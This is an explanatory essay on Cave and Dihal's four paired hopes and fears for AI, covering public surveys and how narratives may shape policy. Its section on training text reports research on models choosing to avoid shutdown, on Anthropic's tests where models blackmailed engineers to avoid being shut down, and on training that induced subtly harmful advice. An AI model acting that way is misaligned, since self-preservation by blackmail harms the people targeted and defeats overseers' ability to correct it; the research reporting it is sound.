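# Cave and Dihal's Four Hopes and Four Fears for AI, and Their Use in Communicating AI Risk

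## What did Cave and Dihal study, and why do stories about AI matter?

Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal, two researchers at the University of Cambridge, surveyed 300 fictional and non-fictional works and classified what people have imagined intelligent machines might bring into four hopes and four fears for artificial intelligence (AI). They paired each hope with a fear. In their view, control, the power to decide what the technology does, separates the two. *Hopes and fears for intelligent machines in fiction and reality* (2019) is a Perspective, a format in which researchers argue a position, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*.

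Cave and Dihal pair each of four hopes for AI with a fear. Immortality is the hope for a much longer life, and inhumanity is the fear of losing one's identity in the process. Ease is the hope for a life free of work, and obsolescence is the fear of becoming redundant. Gratification is the hope that AI will fulfil one's desires, and alienation is the fear that people will become redundant to each other. Dominance is the hope for power over others through AI, and uprising is the fear that AI will turn against us.

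Cave, a philosopher of technology and former British diplomat, was then executive director of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. Harry Armstrong reported in *AI: what's the worst that could happen?* (2017) that the centre opened in October 2016 as a collaboration between Cambridge, Oxford, Imperial College London and Berkeley, with a ten-year grant of £10 million. Dihal was the postdoctoral researcher on the centre's AI narratives project.

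*Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter* (2018), a Royal Society report that Cave and Dihal helped to write, defines an AI narrative as any portrayal of a machine to which people ascribe intelligence. In *The automaton chronicles*, an essay for *Nature*, Cave and Dihal (2018) traced such machines from the golden handmaidens that the god Hephaestus makes in Homer's *Iliad*, through a talking bronze head attributed by rumour to the medieval scholar Roger Bacon, to the android hosts of the television series *Westworld*. The report also includes non-fiction, such as a 2014 newspaper article in which Stephen Hawking and three other scientists named the eradication of war, disease and poverty among the things AI might make possible.

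Sorting such works into categories requires interpretation. It is a suitable way to study what people have imagined, but finding out how many people hold a given hope takes an opinion survey, and Cave and Dihal later helped to run one. They presented their categories as "some of the fundamental hopes and fears", not a complete list, so a ninth category would not refute them.

### The AI narratives project

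The Leverhulme Centre ran the project jointly with the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences. Between May 2017 and May 2018 they held four workshops in Cambridge and London. More than 150 experts attended, including computer scientists, literary scholars, journalists, politicians and people from business. The organisers suspected that the common stories about AI had lost touch with the science and focused too much on fear, and that too narrow a group of people was writing them. The first workshop covered the most common stories and their origins. At the second, scientists who had been through public arguments over nuclear power, genetically modified crops and climate change described their experiences. The last two covered the choices that communicators face and how stories affect AI research.

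Participants discussed the hopes and fears at these workshops before the 2019 article appeared, and they kept returning to control. Gabriel Recchia, another Cambridge researcher, had analysed more than 100,000 film subtitles and found that control, or the loss of it, was a recurring motif in films about AI. Members of the public had raised the same theme in an earlier Royal Society dialogue on machine learning. Both findings support the role that Cave and Dihal give to control, because they come from different material and from people with no stake in the classification.

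In April 2018 the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence also complained that many current hopes and fears were "out of kilter with reality". *Scary Robots*, by Cave, Coughlan and Dihal, quotes this line with approval. The committee's agreement is weaker support than it seems, because the centre had sent it written evidence the previous December, according to the University of Cambridge's *From Homer to HAL*. The Royal Society team judged in 2018 that much of what the stories focused on was decades if not centuries away. But within seven years an AI company reported that its own models and those of other firms had resorted to blackmail in tests.

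### From story to law

Cave and Dihal also argued, in *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality*, that perceptions of AI, however detached from the technology itself, can influence how people develop, deploy and regulate it. This claim is why their classification matters outside literary studies. The evidence for influence on development, deployment and regulation differs a good deal.

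Stories about AI can affect regulation because politicians may respond to the stories their voters believe or may believe the stories themselves. The Royal Society team thought inflated hopes might persuade a government to leave an industry alone, while false fears might lead it to restrict useful technology too heavily. But some workshop participants thought fear had partly helped in the case of nuclear power, by making researchers build safety into their working culture.

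*AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026) reviews 81 academic papers on existential risk from AI, meaning the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future. It opens with examples from politics. Speaking to the European Parliament in September 2023, Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, repeated an extinction warning from the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco organisation. The Center also helped draft SB 1047, a Californian bill that would have required safety tests of AI models and made large companies legally liable, but the governor rejected it.

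So campaigners' wording can reach the top of a government, but this does not show that the story persuaded anyone there. Prominent AI scientists had signed the Center's statement, and a politician might trust their authority or find their argument sound without any help from a narrative. Bareis and colleagues did not set out to measure this. Their 81 papers are evidence of how academics argue about existential risk, but not of what legislators do with those arguments.

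Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, compared three manifestos. One, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation, warns that AI could wipe out humanity. In the others, the investor Marc Andreessen calls for faster technological growth, and the Distributed AI Research Institute wants technology to serve marginalised communities. Oldenburg and Papyshev conclude that visions like these have the potential to narrow the range of policies a government will consider. Their caution is justified, because three manifestos can show what their writers want from governments but not what governments did. They also cite an earlier analysis of policy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany, all of which present AI as inevitable and disruptive. This is more direct evidence because it shows that such narratives appear in official policy,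 but it doesn't show that a different narrative would have produced a different policy.

They also observe that Andreessen dismisses cautious critics by associating their views with *Frankenstein* and the *Terminator*, so a film that frightens one person about AI can give another an excuse to ignore the risk. Bareis and colleagues credit political ties like Andreessen's with helping to move existential risk to the centre of American policymaking, whereas Oldenburg and Papyshev treat his manifesto as directly opposed to that concern. If researchers cannot agree on which story someone is telling, they will struggle to trace its effect on the law.

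### From story to use

There is less evidence on deployment, meaning whether and where people use AI. Cave and colleagues argue that misplaced trust has already exposed people to manipulation and loss of privacy. They also argue that exaggerated fears could stop hospitals from adopting better diagnostic systems, which is plausible but still a prediction.

Researchers have started to collect evidence of the perceptions that such an argument depends on. *From tools to thieves* (2025) collected metaphors for AI from people in the United States, because people often struggle to put their view of a complex system into words. Even a strong link between people's metaphors and their willingness to use AI wouldn't show which influenced the other, because using a chatbot every day may change how someone pictures it. The Royal Society's public dialogues also give some reason to doubt that general stories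 determine people's attitudes to AI. Participants judged each application separately, and wanted to know who would benefit and why anyone needed the system at all.

### From story to machine

Stories may influence the people who build AI. Dihal has pointed out that Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, which Asimov devised to generate plots, appeared in a US Navy report. Qualitative research at the third workshop suggested that science fiction significantly influences AI researchers, and the Royal Society team wanted to check this with a large survey.

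Researchers have since found a way stories can influence AI without an engineer believing them. Language models, the systems behind chatbots, learn from huge collections of text that include science fiction and essays about dangerous AI. Cave and Dihal's claim was about human perceptions, so experiments on training text test a related claim, not the same one. These experiments have a major advantage, though, because researchers can change the text and keep the rest of the training the same.

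Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, did this by training four versions of a fairly small model from scratch. One learned from ordinary web text, and another from web text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two learned from the ordinary text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, which described AI systems behaving either badly or well in high-stakes situations. The researchers then gave each model 4,174 short scenarios with a choice between an aligned action, meaning one in keeping with what its developers intend, and a misaligned one, such as avoiding a shutdown or grabbing resources. They held back some scenarios when writing the synthetic documents. The table gives the share of scenarios in which each model picked the misaligned action.

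| Training text | Scenarios that the synthetic documents covered | Scenarios held back |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Text about AI clearly affects these models, but the evidence against frightening stories in particular is weaker. The filter removed general discussion of AI as well as hostile characters such as HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from removing fiction. Adding documents about badly behaved AI raised the share of misaligned choices by only six percentage points, and didn't raise it at all on the held-out scenarios. After the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant, the model given these extra documents did better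 than the one trained on ordinary text, although bad examples added late in training could have a lasting effect. These results all come from forced-choice questions given to models much less capable than the best ones, and Tice and colleagues acknowledge that such questions are a simple test.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported in 2025 that Claude and other companies' models sometimes blackmailed engineers in invented test scenarios to avoid being shut down. It later made a bolder claim, writing on X that the original source of this behaviour was "internet text that portrays AI as evil" (Euronews, 2026). Its researchers give a more qualified account in *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026). They attribute the behaviour mostly to gaps in safety training, which had consisted largely of ordinary chat and had not prepared the model to use software tools.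 They think that where this training falls short, the model falls back on what its original training text led it to expect of an AI, and they consider science fiction the most likely source of those expectations.

They tested the idea by training the model on documents about Claude's constitution, the company's written account of the character it wants the model to have, and on stories about admirable AI. This cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Good stories evidently help, but this doesn't show that bad ones caused the blackmail, because training without any stories about AI also worked. Training on chats in which Claude advised a user about an ethical dilemma reduced this kind of misconduct in the tests to zero.

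The two groups also got different results from fiction. When Tice and colleagues trained models on stories, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a steadfast AI companion, the stories had much less effect than plain documents about AI conduct. Tice and colleagues suggest this was because plot and scenery took up much of the text, and because the plain documents were more similar to the test questions. Kutasov and colleagues had their stories written specifically to show an AI acting on the constitution, which may be why they worked better.

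Stories without machines in them can also affect how an AI behaves. In *Story Imprinting* (2026), researchers trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories about people giving each other advice. In 100 of them, a helpful character was insulted and then began giving subtly harmful advice. The trained model gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations with a rude user and in none with a polite one. A model trained only on harmless stories did so in 0.9% of the rude conversations. The researchers also found that an assistant picks up habits more readily from characters who resemble it, particularly if they are helpful. If this also holds for ordinary training, a polite human adviser with a hidden grudge might influence a chatbot more than the Terminator does, but a collection of AI narratives would not include that adviser.

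### An English-speaking collection

The main limit of the 2019 classification is geographical. It covers what Cave and colleagues call "Anglophone Western narratives about AI", and the Royal Society's project had the same limit. Beth Singler, one of the project's researchers, told the University of Cambridge that most of the narratives are written for and by young white men.

In Britain, the Terminator is the most common symbol of an intelligent machine, and many news outlets use its picture when they cover AI safety. In Japan, according to the Royal Society, it is Doraemon, a podgy, friendly blue robot cat. Like Western fiction, Japanese fiction tends to give machines bodies, but it presents them more often as friends or tools than as servants. Workshop participants suggested that the Western fear of domination by AI may echo colonial history, in which one group justified its rule over another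 by claiming superior intelligence. If so, some of the eight categories may not apply well outside the West. But two characters are weak evidence about a whole culture, and the Royal Society team used them to argue for more research.

The Leverhulme Centre took that up in a successor project, Global AI Narratives, and Cave co-edited *Imagining AI: How the World Sees Intelligent Machines* (2023). Other researchers have surveyed public opinion across several countries. *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (2020) reports a survey of 10,005 people in eight countries, run partly because so much earlier work covered only Western, English-speaking settings. Bode and colleagues (2024), in *Cross cultural narratives of weaponised artificial intelligence*, surveyed people in countries including France, India and Japan about AI weapons. Respondents knew little about the technology and were unsure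 of it, but on the whole they viewed it negatively and wanted it regulated. The robot stories that are popular in a country may therefore be a poor guide to what its people think of a particular use of AI.

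## What are the four hopes, and how does each lead to a fear?

In their *Nature* essay, Cave and Dihal wrote that people want intelligent machines to be the perfect oracle, servant, soldier and lover. A simple tool can't fill these roles. A servant has to understand an order and a soldier has to respond to an enemy, so the machine needs intellect and agency (the ability to pursue a goal by its own decisions). But a machine with those qualities could refuse to serve. People want machines that are "superhuman in capacity, but subhuman in status", and Cave and Dihal trace the fear of rebels such as HAL to that conflict. In a lecture for Cambridge's Institute of Continuing Education, Dihal added that such hopes lead people to project humanlike qualities onto machines, which makes the imagined machines unpredictable.

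The 2019 article extends the idea to all four pairs by arguing that the abilities that serve a hope under control can produce the corresponding fear without it. Cave and Dihal wrote that the hopeful stories contain "inherent instabilities", a phrase that Cave and colleagues quote, because the conditions for fulfilling a hope also make a dystopia possible. This claim is about what could happen and doesn't estimate how likely it is. It also applies to most powerful technologies, since an aircraft that can carry passengers can carry bombs. In the essay, agency sets AI apart, but the pairs differ a good deal in how much agency they require.

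The hopes also build on one another. In Cave and colleagues' account, people first want to stay alive and healthy, then to escape drudgery, and then to enjoy the time this frees up. Dominance gives them the power to protect that way of life.

### Immortality and inhumanity

This hope begins with ordinary medicine. Cave and colleagues give the examples of personalised treatment and drug discovery, which need a machine that can find patterns in biological data but not one with a will of its own.

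The hope then becomes more radical. Baker (2024), in *Uncertainties and ambivalence surrounding AI*, discusses each pair in the 2019 article and describes medicines that stop the body ageing, then the merging of body and machine, and finally the transfer of a mind out of its body. The hope becomes the fear when the survivor is no longer the person who wanted to survive. When that happens depends on what makes someone the same person over time, which philosophers still dispute.

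Some people already propose becoming partly machine. According to Nautilus' *Would You Survive a Merger with AI?* (2019), Elon Musk founded Neuralink to connect brains directly to computers. Supporters of merging with AI present it as a path to immortality and a way for workers to avoid being outmoded by machines. Someone might therefore risk inhumanity to escape obsolescence, so the pairs of hopes and fears are not fully separate.

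"Be Right Back", an episode of the TV series *Black Mirror*, is about a smaller version of the same hope. Martha's partner Ash dies in a car crash, and she replaces him with a duplicate built from the messages and videos he left behind. The Ringer's *Are Hosts, Replicants, and Robot Clones Closer Than We Think?* (2018) compares this to the monkey's paw, a charm in a horror story that grants wishes with terrible consequences. The duplicate does what Martha tells it to, and its obedience convinces her that it isn't Ash, who used to argue with her.

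In *Altered Carbon*, another series The Ringer discusses, the technology works for both rich and poor, but the poor come back in whatever bodies are left over while the richest 1 percent pursue a more pleasant afterlife.

### Ease and obsolescence

To free people from work, a machine has to be competent at many tasks and reliable enough to do them without supervision. This hope becomes a fear when the machine does the work so well that nobody needs the person who used to do it. That can happen even when the machine works as intended, since a system that gives its owner more free time can also leave an employee without a wage.

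Sartori and Bocca (2022), in *Minding the gap(s)*, rename this hope "freedom", which makes it clearer how much the hope depends on who supports people financially when they no longer work. One media scholar interviewed for a British study hoped for a future that would also mean mass job loss, in which AI sweeps the streets, collects the rubbish and does the taxes, while people paint and invent new religions.

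Jack Williamson's story "With Folded Hands" (1947) presents the problem without its financial side. Its robots are ordered to serve and obey people and to guard them from harm, and they apply the last order so strictly that they forbid anything risky, including most work and sport. They operate on the brains of people who remain unhappy. In the film *WALL-E* (2008), the passengers of a giant spaceship have robots to meet every need and can barely walk.

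These characters have lost their purpose rather than their income. "Redundant" can describe either loss, but the difference matters because a government could replace a lost wage much more easily than a lost purpose.

### Gratification and alienation

Baker quotes a line from the 2019 article saying that AI "promises to automate – and thus uncomplicate – the fulfillment of every desire". The Royal Society report's examples range from entertainment to companionship. A machine companion needs to work out what its user wants and provide it, with endless patience and no competing wishes.

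Human friends get tired, disagree, and want something in return. The hope for an artificial friend becomes a fear when people who are used to one start to find other people too much trouble. Unusually, this fear can come true even for someone who never uses the technology. A person who refuses an artificial friend can still become lonely if everyone else accepts one.

E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops" describes such a society. People live alone in underground rooms, talk to each other through a machine that supplies everything they need, and find physical contact distasteful. They come to worship the machine, and then it fails. In an older story, E. T. A. Hoffmann's "The Sandman" (1816), the danger is deception instead. Its hero, Nathanael, falls in love with Olimpia and is driven to suicide when he discovers that she is an automaton.

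Knowing what a machine is may not protect people from becoming attached to it. In 2022 Google assigned its engineer Blake Lemoine to test LaMDA, a language model, for hateful or discriminatory language. Lemoine became convinced that it was sentient and went public, and Google fired him. Bory, Natale and Katzenbach (2024) recount in *Strong and weak AI narratives* that he had compared it to a child of seven or eight who happened to know physics. They also note that some users of Replika, a companion chatbot, believe it has emotions, while others regard it as software that imitates conversation. Both cases are evidence of attachment to a machine, but not evidence that anyone gave up human company for it.

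### Dominance and uprising

Cave and colleagues present power over others as a means of defence and security. The same weapon can serve for defence or conquest, but defence is much easier to present as a hope.

Dominance is the hope that requires the machine to have the most agency. A weapon that waits for a human decision is slower than one that picks its own targets, so a military has a reason to let the weapon make more of the decision. The hope becomes a fear of uprising when the machine picks targets its owners didn't intend, including, in the worst case, the owners themselves.

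Talos, the bronze giant of Greek myth, patrolled the shores of Crete and threw boulders at invaders. Cave and Dihal think most humanlike machines in classical stories stood for simple hopes, such as a soldier who never tires or a servant who always obeys. Rebellion became the most powerful fear much later. In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), from which the word "robot" comes, the robots destroy the people who made them. In *The Terminator* (1984), Skynet, a defence network with much the same job as Talos, becomes self-aware, escapes its makers' control and starts a nuclear war against humanity.

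The fear can be useful to those who hold the weapons. Bory and colleagues cite research that found echoes of the *Terminator* and *Alien* films in a 2013 shift in American military policy from machines that carry out missions towards machines that perform them autonomously. They also cite work on armed forces that exaggerate the autonomy of their weapons to deter enemies, so a frightening description of a weapon may come from its owner as well as its critics.

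### Does control mean the same thing in every pair?

In an uprising, the simplest case, the owners lose control to the machine. This matches the *Nature* essay's argument about agency. The blackmail tests on AI models produced a small version of this loss of control.

The word "control" fits the other three pairs less well than it fits uprising, where an off switch would have stopped Skynet. In obsolescence, a company may keep complete control of its machines while the workers those machines replace have no say, and an off switch wouldn't give the workers their jobs back. In inhumanity and alienation, people may get exactly what they asked for. Martha can order the duplicate of Ash to do anything, and a lonely person can switch a chatbot off at any time.

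Sartori and Bocca's summary of the pairs is uneven in the same way. They mention escape from human control only for uprising. For alienation, they describe a "drift" in which the hope is fulfilled too well, and machines become so good at satisfying people's wishes for company that people prefer them to other humans.

Dominance is a problem even when control works perfectly. Talos was doing what he was built for when he hit sailors with boulders, and they had every reason to fear him. Cave and colleagues make the related point that modern weapons can worry people whichever country owns them, partly because people may not think of the military as theirs.

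Cave and Dihal also attribute some of the horror at machines to their unnaturalness, which is a different cause from loss of control. The *Nature* essay retells a legend that spread after the death of the philosopher René Descartes. In the legend, he had a clockwork copy made of his daughter Francine, who had died of scarlet fever at five, and took it in a casket on a voyage to Sweden. Suspicious sailors forced the casket open, and when the mechanical child sat up, they threw it overboard, although it had disobeyed nobody.

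Defining "control" broadly enough to cover one's own desires and what the rest of society does would save the idea only by making "losing control" mean little more than "turning out badly". Loss of control would then no longer explain why a hope becomes a fear.

A better defence is to treat control as explaining people's attitudes to AI. The experts at the Royal Society's workshops discussed how far *perceived* control determines whether people see AI positively or negatively, and the abstract of *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* refers to "the notion of control". The framework then doesn't need the same kind of control for every pair. A factory owner may look forward to automation that her employee dreads, because she will direct it and he won't. This claim is more modest than saying that control determines what the technology does to people, but a survey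 or an experiment could test it.

### What do the pairs leave out?

Of the jobs that Cave and Dihal listed in *Nature*, the servant, the soldier and the lover each correspond to one of the four pairs of hopes and fears, but the oracle doesn't. Stories about machines that can answer any question go back at least to Roger Bacon's bronze head. People still have this hope and a matching fear, which would make a natural fifth pair. *The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes* (2025) reports the hopes and fears about AI of 330 people, who were representative of the United States population by age, sex, ethnicity and politics. Better access to information came up 50 times among the hopes, and the spread of misinformation came up 55 times among the fears.

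The same study gives some idea of how much else the framework misses. Participants most often feared fewer jobs (144 mentions), and 49 mentions concerned AI becoming uncontrollable. Both fears clearly fit the framework. But participants also mentioned irresponsible use by countries or businesses (66 times), opaque decisions (27), bias (26) and loss of privacy (17). With misinformation, these make up 191 of the 493 mentions of fears in the table, or nearly two fifths. Some of the irresponsible use might count as dominance, so the gap is probably a little smaller.

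In most of these cases, the machine is useful to its owner but harms someone else. Sartori and Bocca give the example of recruitment software that favours men. No one has lost control of the software, and the employer may not notice the fault. A government that watches its citizens, or a criminal who uses AI to write convincing fraudulent messages, has not lost control either. The fear that Cave and Dihal pair with dominance is the owners' fear, and the people those owners dominate have no category of their own. Surveillance, fraud and the concentration of power in a few companies could still be put under dominance if it included the experience of people under someone else's power.

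Environmental impact is even harder to fit into the four hopes and fears, because the electricity a data centre uses and the labour of maintaining it are side effects of AI whatever people hope to do with it.

Baker's reading of *Minority Report* (2002) illustrates the problem. In the film, police arrest people for murders they have not yet committed, in a city where cameras identify everyone by their eyes. Baker finds all four of Cave and Dihal's fears in it, but the loss of privacy, which she describes in most detail, is not one of the four. If a film about surveillance can exemplify every fear, the categories are too loose to show what the film is about. The film is also a slightly odd choice, since three psychic humans make the predictions rather than a computer.

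The choice of material probably explains some of the gaps. Baker reports that the works Cave and Dihal surveyed include the 35 highest-grossing robot films. A film needs characters and a visible conflict, and biased software provides neither. Cave and colleagues themselves warn that picturing AI as a robot could lead the public to worry about killer machines rather than algorithmic bias.

In the summer of 2020, Chubb, Reed and Cowling asked 25 academics from fields including computing, literature and AI ethics which stories about AI they thought were missing (*Expert views about missing AI narratives*, 2022). The interviewees thought the common stories were polarised between threats and miracle cures, and that these drew attention away from what AI was already doing. They wanted more stories about everyday uses such as gardening and cleaning, and about social justice, health and the environment.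 Several also asked who gets to decide what "we" want from AI. One interviewee with very poor eyesight longed for a self-driving car, while their partner hated the idea.

The interviewees listed surveillance and the power of technology companies among the dominant stories, not the missing ones, and one predicted that the future would be "more like Google than like The Terminator". If they were right, the framework leaves out stories that were already common by 2020, as well as neglected ones. But Chubb and colleagues point out that they studied what experts believed about AI stories, not the stories themselves. Some of the experts' beliefs have become harder to defend. One scientist called the idea that AI could substitute for humans "absolute nonsense", and almost all the interviewees thought superintelligence belonged in fiction.

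Bory and colleagues divide the stories differently. In a "strong" AI narrative, a machine has humanlike or superhuman abilities, such as consciousness. A "weak" one is about a system built for a limited task, such as a voice assistant, and its effects. Both kinds appear in fiction and in accounts of real technology. Steven Soderbergh's thriller *Kimi* (2022) is about a voice assistant, while Lemoine told a strong story about a real product.

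The division between existing products and imagined successors applies within each of the four pairs. Immortality, for example, includes both drug discovery and mind uploading. The division is a useful addition to the framework because a writer who has placed a claim in a pair still needs to know which kind of technology it concerns.

Bory and colleagues go further and argue that strong narratives draw attention and money away from bias, fake news and copyright. They present no measurements of this, and one of their own examples counts against the claim. Early policy documents make grand claims, including a draft European Parliament report that suggested thinking of AI as a fifth element after air, earth, water and fire. But Bory and colleagues acknowledge that the European Union's AI Act lists practical risks in areas such as education, public services and border control, so in this case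 the grand language did not keep ordinary harms out of the law. Oldenburg and Papyshev found a similar concern with present harms in the manifesto of the Distributed AI Research Institute, which treats AI neither as an existential threat nor as an engine of growth.

The boundary between strong and weak AI has also become harder to draw. In 2024 Bory and colleagues classed every existing system, including ChatGPT, as weak on the grounds that each worked only in a limited domain. But general-purpose models now write software and do research mathematics. Existing models have also resorted to blackmail in tests, so a story about a machine acting against its owners can now be set in the present.

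## Do people share these hopes and fears, and can a message change them?

Cave and Dihal worked with Kate Coughlan of the BBC to ask people in the United Kingdom about all eight hopes and fears, to find out whether the public shares what writers have imagined. They published the results in 2019, well before ChatGPT appeared, so the figures come from a public that had mostly never used a chatbot.

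### The British survey of 2019

The market research agency GfK surveyed 1,078 members of an online panel, and the researchers weighted the answers to match the UK population. 85% of respondents had heard of AI, and only they continued the survey. GfK first asked them to describe AI in their own words, and a quarter of the 622 people who did so mentioned robots.

They then read eight one-sentence statements in random order. The survey did not label the statements as hopes or fears, or indicate that they belonged in pairs. The statement for ease was that AI might simplify daily life by letting people ask computers to do more tasks. The statement for uprising was that AI might enable computers to become more powerful than us. People said whether they had come across each idea before, then rated it from 1 (concerned) to 10 (excited) and from 1 (unlikely) to 10 (likely). Cave and colleagues counted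 scores of 1 to 3 as concerned or unlikely, and 8 to 10 as excited or likely.

| Narrative | Recognised | Excited | Concerned | Likely | Unlikely |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immortality | 19% | 25% | 21% | 19% | 28% |
| Inhumanity | 13% | 8% | 38% | 12% | 30% |
| Ease | 53% | 29% | 13% | 48% | 5% |
| Obsolescence | 55% | 8% | 51% | 35% | 12% |
| Gratification | 16% | 11% | 30% | 18% | 26% |
| Alienation | 20% | 8% | 51% | 18% | 25% |
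| Dominance | 30% | 17% | 34% | 42% | 7% |
| Uprising | 44% | 7% | 45% | 30% | 16% |

Only ease and immortality excited more people than they worried, and the margin for immortality was small. Gratification and dominance worried more people than they excited, although Cave and Dihal had classed both as hopes.

Between 30% and 48% of respondents thought each of ease, dominance, obsolescence and uprising was likely to come true, although Cave and colleagues write that most did. For each of these four, more people gave a high score than a low one. The wording probably raised these scores. As the researchers point out, some statements described a gradual change, such as smarter weapons, and others an extreme, such as living forever. Someone who expected great advances in medicine but not eternal life would have had to call immortality unlikely.

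In the survey, 61.8% of respondents also said they did not feel able to influence how AI develops. Some thought they were too old for anyone to listen to them, some thought the technology would advance whatever anyone did, and others said that nobody had asked them. If control separates a hope from a fear, as the framework suggests, people who feel they have some influence over AI should find the same statement less worrying than people who feel they have none. Cave and colleagues report only that feeling powerless was unrelated to which of the narratives people had heard of, so the survey does not test this idea.

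### Did people see one scenario behind each pair?

Cave and colleagues drew a more ambitious conclusion from the table, arguing that many people recognise a single scenario behind both the hope and the fear in a pair, such as AI taking over more human jobs, and react to it according to their disposition, however it is worded. They took this as support for instability, the claim that the conditions that fulfil a hope also make the paired fear possible.

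Part of Cave and Dihal's evidence for their pairs is that people had heard of the hope and the fear in each pair about equally often. This is true of ease and obsolescence (53% and 55%), but much less so of dominance and uprising (30% and 44%). There are 24 ways to match four hopes with four fears, and only one fits the recognition figures more closely than theirs. It pairs immortality with alienation and gratification with inhumanity. A random matching would therefore fit at least as well as theirs one time in twelve, so the figures give their pairs some support, but not much.

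The totals also don't show what any one person had in mind. The 53% who recognised ease and the 55% who recognised obsolescence could be mostly different people, with as few as 8% of respondents recognising both. Two ideas about work may also be equally familiar simply because newspapers write a lot about work.

The other evidence is that two of the hopes worried people. But someone can dislike smarter weapons because weapons kill people, without imagining that they might turn on their owners. A "perfect friend" that meets our every desire may also seem unpleasant in itself. The gratification figures are a little odd too, because the average score was 6, just on the excited side of the scale, although nearly three times as many people were concerned as excited. Both figures can be right only if the people in between mostly chose 6 or 7, which would make mild interest the typical reaction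 to an artificial friend.

The same table contains the strongest evidence against a common scenario. Ease worried 13% of people and obsolescence worried 51%. If people had seen the same future behind both statements and reacted to that, the figures should have been much closer. But the obsolescence statement was badly worded. It covered relationships and socialising as well as jobs, which Cave and colleagues acknowledge was an oversight. It therefore overlapped with alienation, and some of the 51% may have been worried about loneliness.

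Sartori and Bocca emailed a survey with reworded versions of the eight narratives to all students and staff at the University of Bologna. The 5,391 people who completed it were not representative of Italy, since 77% were under 30. They were also much more worried than the British respondents, but the surveys measured worry differently. The Italian results divide people into the excited and the concerned, whereas the British scale had a middle position.

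The contrast between ease and obsolescence was even sharper in Bologna. Ease, which Sartori and Bocca call freedom, worried 25% of women and 21% of men, while obsolescence worried 93% and 81%. Immortality, one of the two hopes that did well in Britain, worried 77% of women and 64% of men. Alienation was the most worrying narrative, at 97% and 91%, and most respondents thought it likely within 15 years.

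People with a computing degree were much less likely to hold some fears, but only slightly less likely to hold others. Among them, 69% worried about dehumanisation (the Italian version of inhumanity), compared with 88% of people with no computing background. For alienation, the figures were 92% and 96%. Knowing how a machine works may make it seem less likely to change what a human being is, but it does little to reassure people about how others will choose to spend their time.

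### Which fears lead now?

Newer polls don't use the eight statements, but some of their questions are similar. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that in June 2026, 71% of American adults expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% two years earlier. Only 5% expected more jobs. 52% were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, and 9% were more excited. The poll covered 3,488 people, with a margin of error of 1.8 percentage points.

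Many people therefore expect obsolescence, but a fear from outside the framework is about as common. In a Pew survey of 5,119 US adults in February 2026, roughly seven in ten said AI will make their personal information less secure, and 3% said more secure (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026, *Americans and AI 2026*). About two thirds said AI was advancing too quickly, and 67% had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate it effectively. About six in ten lacked confidence in American companies to develop it responsibly. Together with the British result on influence, these answers show that many people doubt both their own control over AI and that of the institutions that are supposed to exercise it for them.

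In the same survey, about three in ten people named chatbots when asked which technology came to mind first when they thought of AI, and only about one in ten mentioned robots or science fiction such as *The Terminator*. One in ten also reported using a chatbot for emotional support. Few British respondents in 2019 thought artificial friends were likely, but people can now form opinions about them from experience.

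People still fear an AI uprising. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, cite polls in which around 60% of people said they were concerned about losing control of AI. But people can tell a pollster they are concerned about something without thinking about it much. In June 2025, the researchers surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries (the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Poland), and respondents ranked AI as a less important problem than war, unemployment, mental health and climate change.

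### What changes in one sitting?

Polls can't show whether a particular description of AI makes people more hopeful or fearful. For that, researchers need to give different people different texts and compare their answers.

People have long worried about anthropomorphic language, which attributes human abilities to a machine, as in "the model thinks". If Cave and Dihal are right that people project humanlike qualities onto machines, such wording might encourage fears of uprising or replacement. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested this on 815 Americans in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*. Each participant answered questions before and after reading seven or eight pages of articles about AI. Four of the five groups read neutral explanations of either language models or recommendation systems (the software that suggests films or products), with or without humanlike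 wording.

The wording made almost no difference. The researchers used Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit an effect with how well they fit no effect. When they combined the data for the two technologies, the results favoured no effect on 12 of 13 measures, including loss of control and the replacement of workers, and were inconclusive on the last. This is stronger evidence of no effect than a failure to find a difference would be, though it doesn't show how years of reading that a computer "thinks" might affect people.

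The fifth group, of 97 people, read a "Doomsday" packet of extracts from a paper on catastrophic AI risks, a newspaper article about the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's warnings, and Anthropic's account of its blackmail tests. Their rating of AI's effect on society fell by 0.40 points on a five-point scale, and their trust in safety testing fell by 0.32. Both scores rose slightly among readers of the neutral packets, so the gap between the groups was larger than these drops.

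The frightening Doomsday packet had no clear effect on fear of losing control. Agreement with statements about losing control fell slightly, by 0.14 points. The likely reason is that the statements changed. Before reading, people considered fairly mild ones, such as that AI can influence opinions. Afterwards they considered much stronger ones, such as that humans may be unable to turn advanced AI off. Agreement fell more in the neutral groups, by between 0.29 and 0.75 points, so the Doomsday readers may have become more fearful than they would otherwise have been. The analysis didn't test this, because it compared them only with their own earlier answers.

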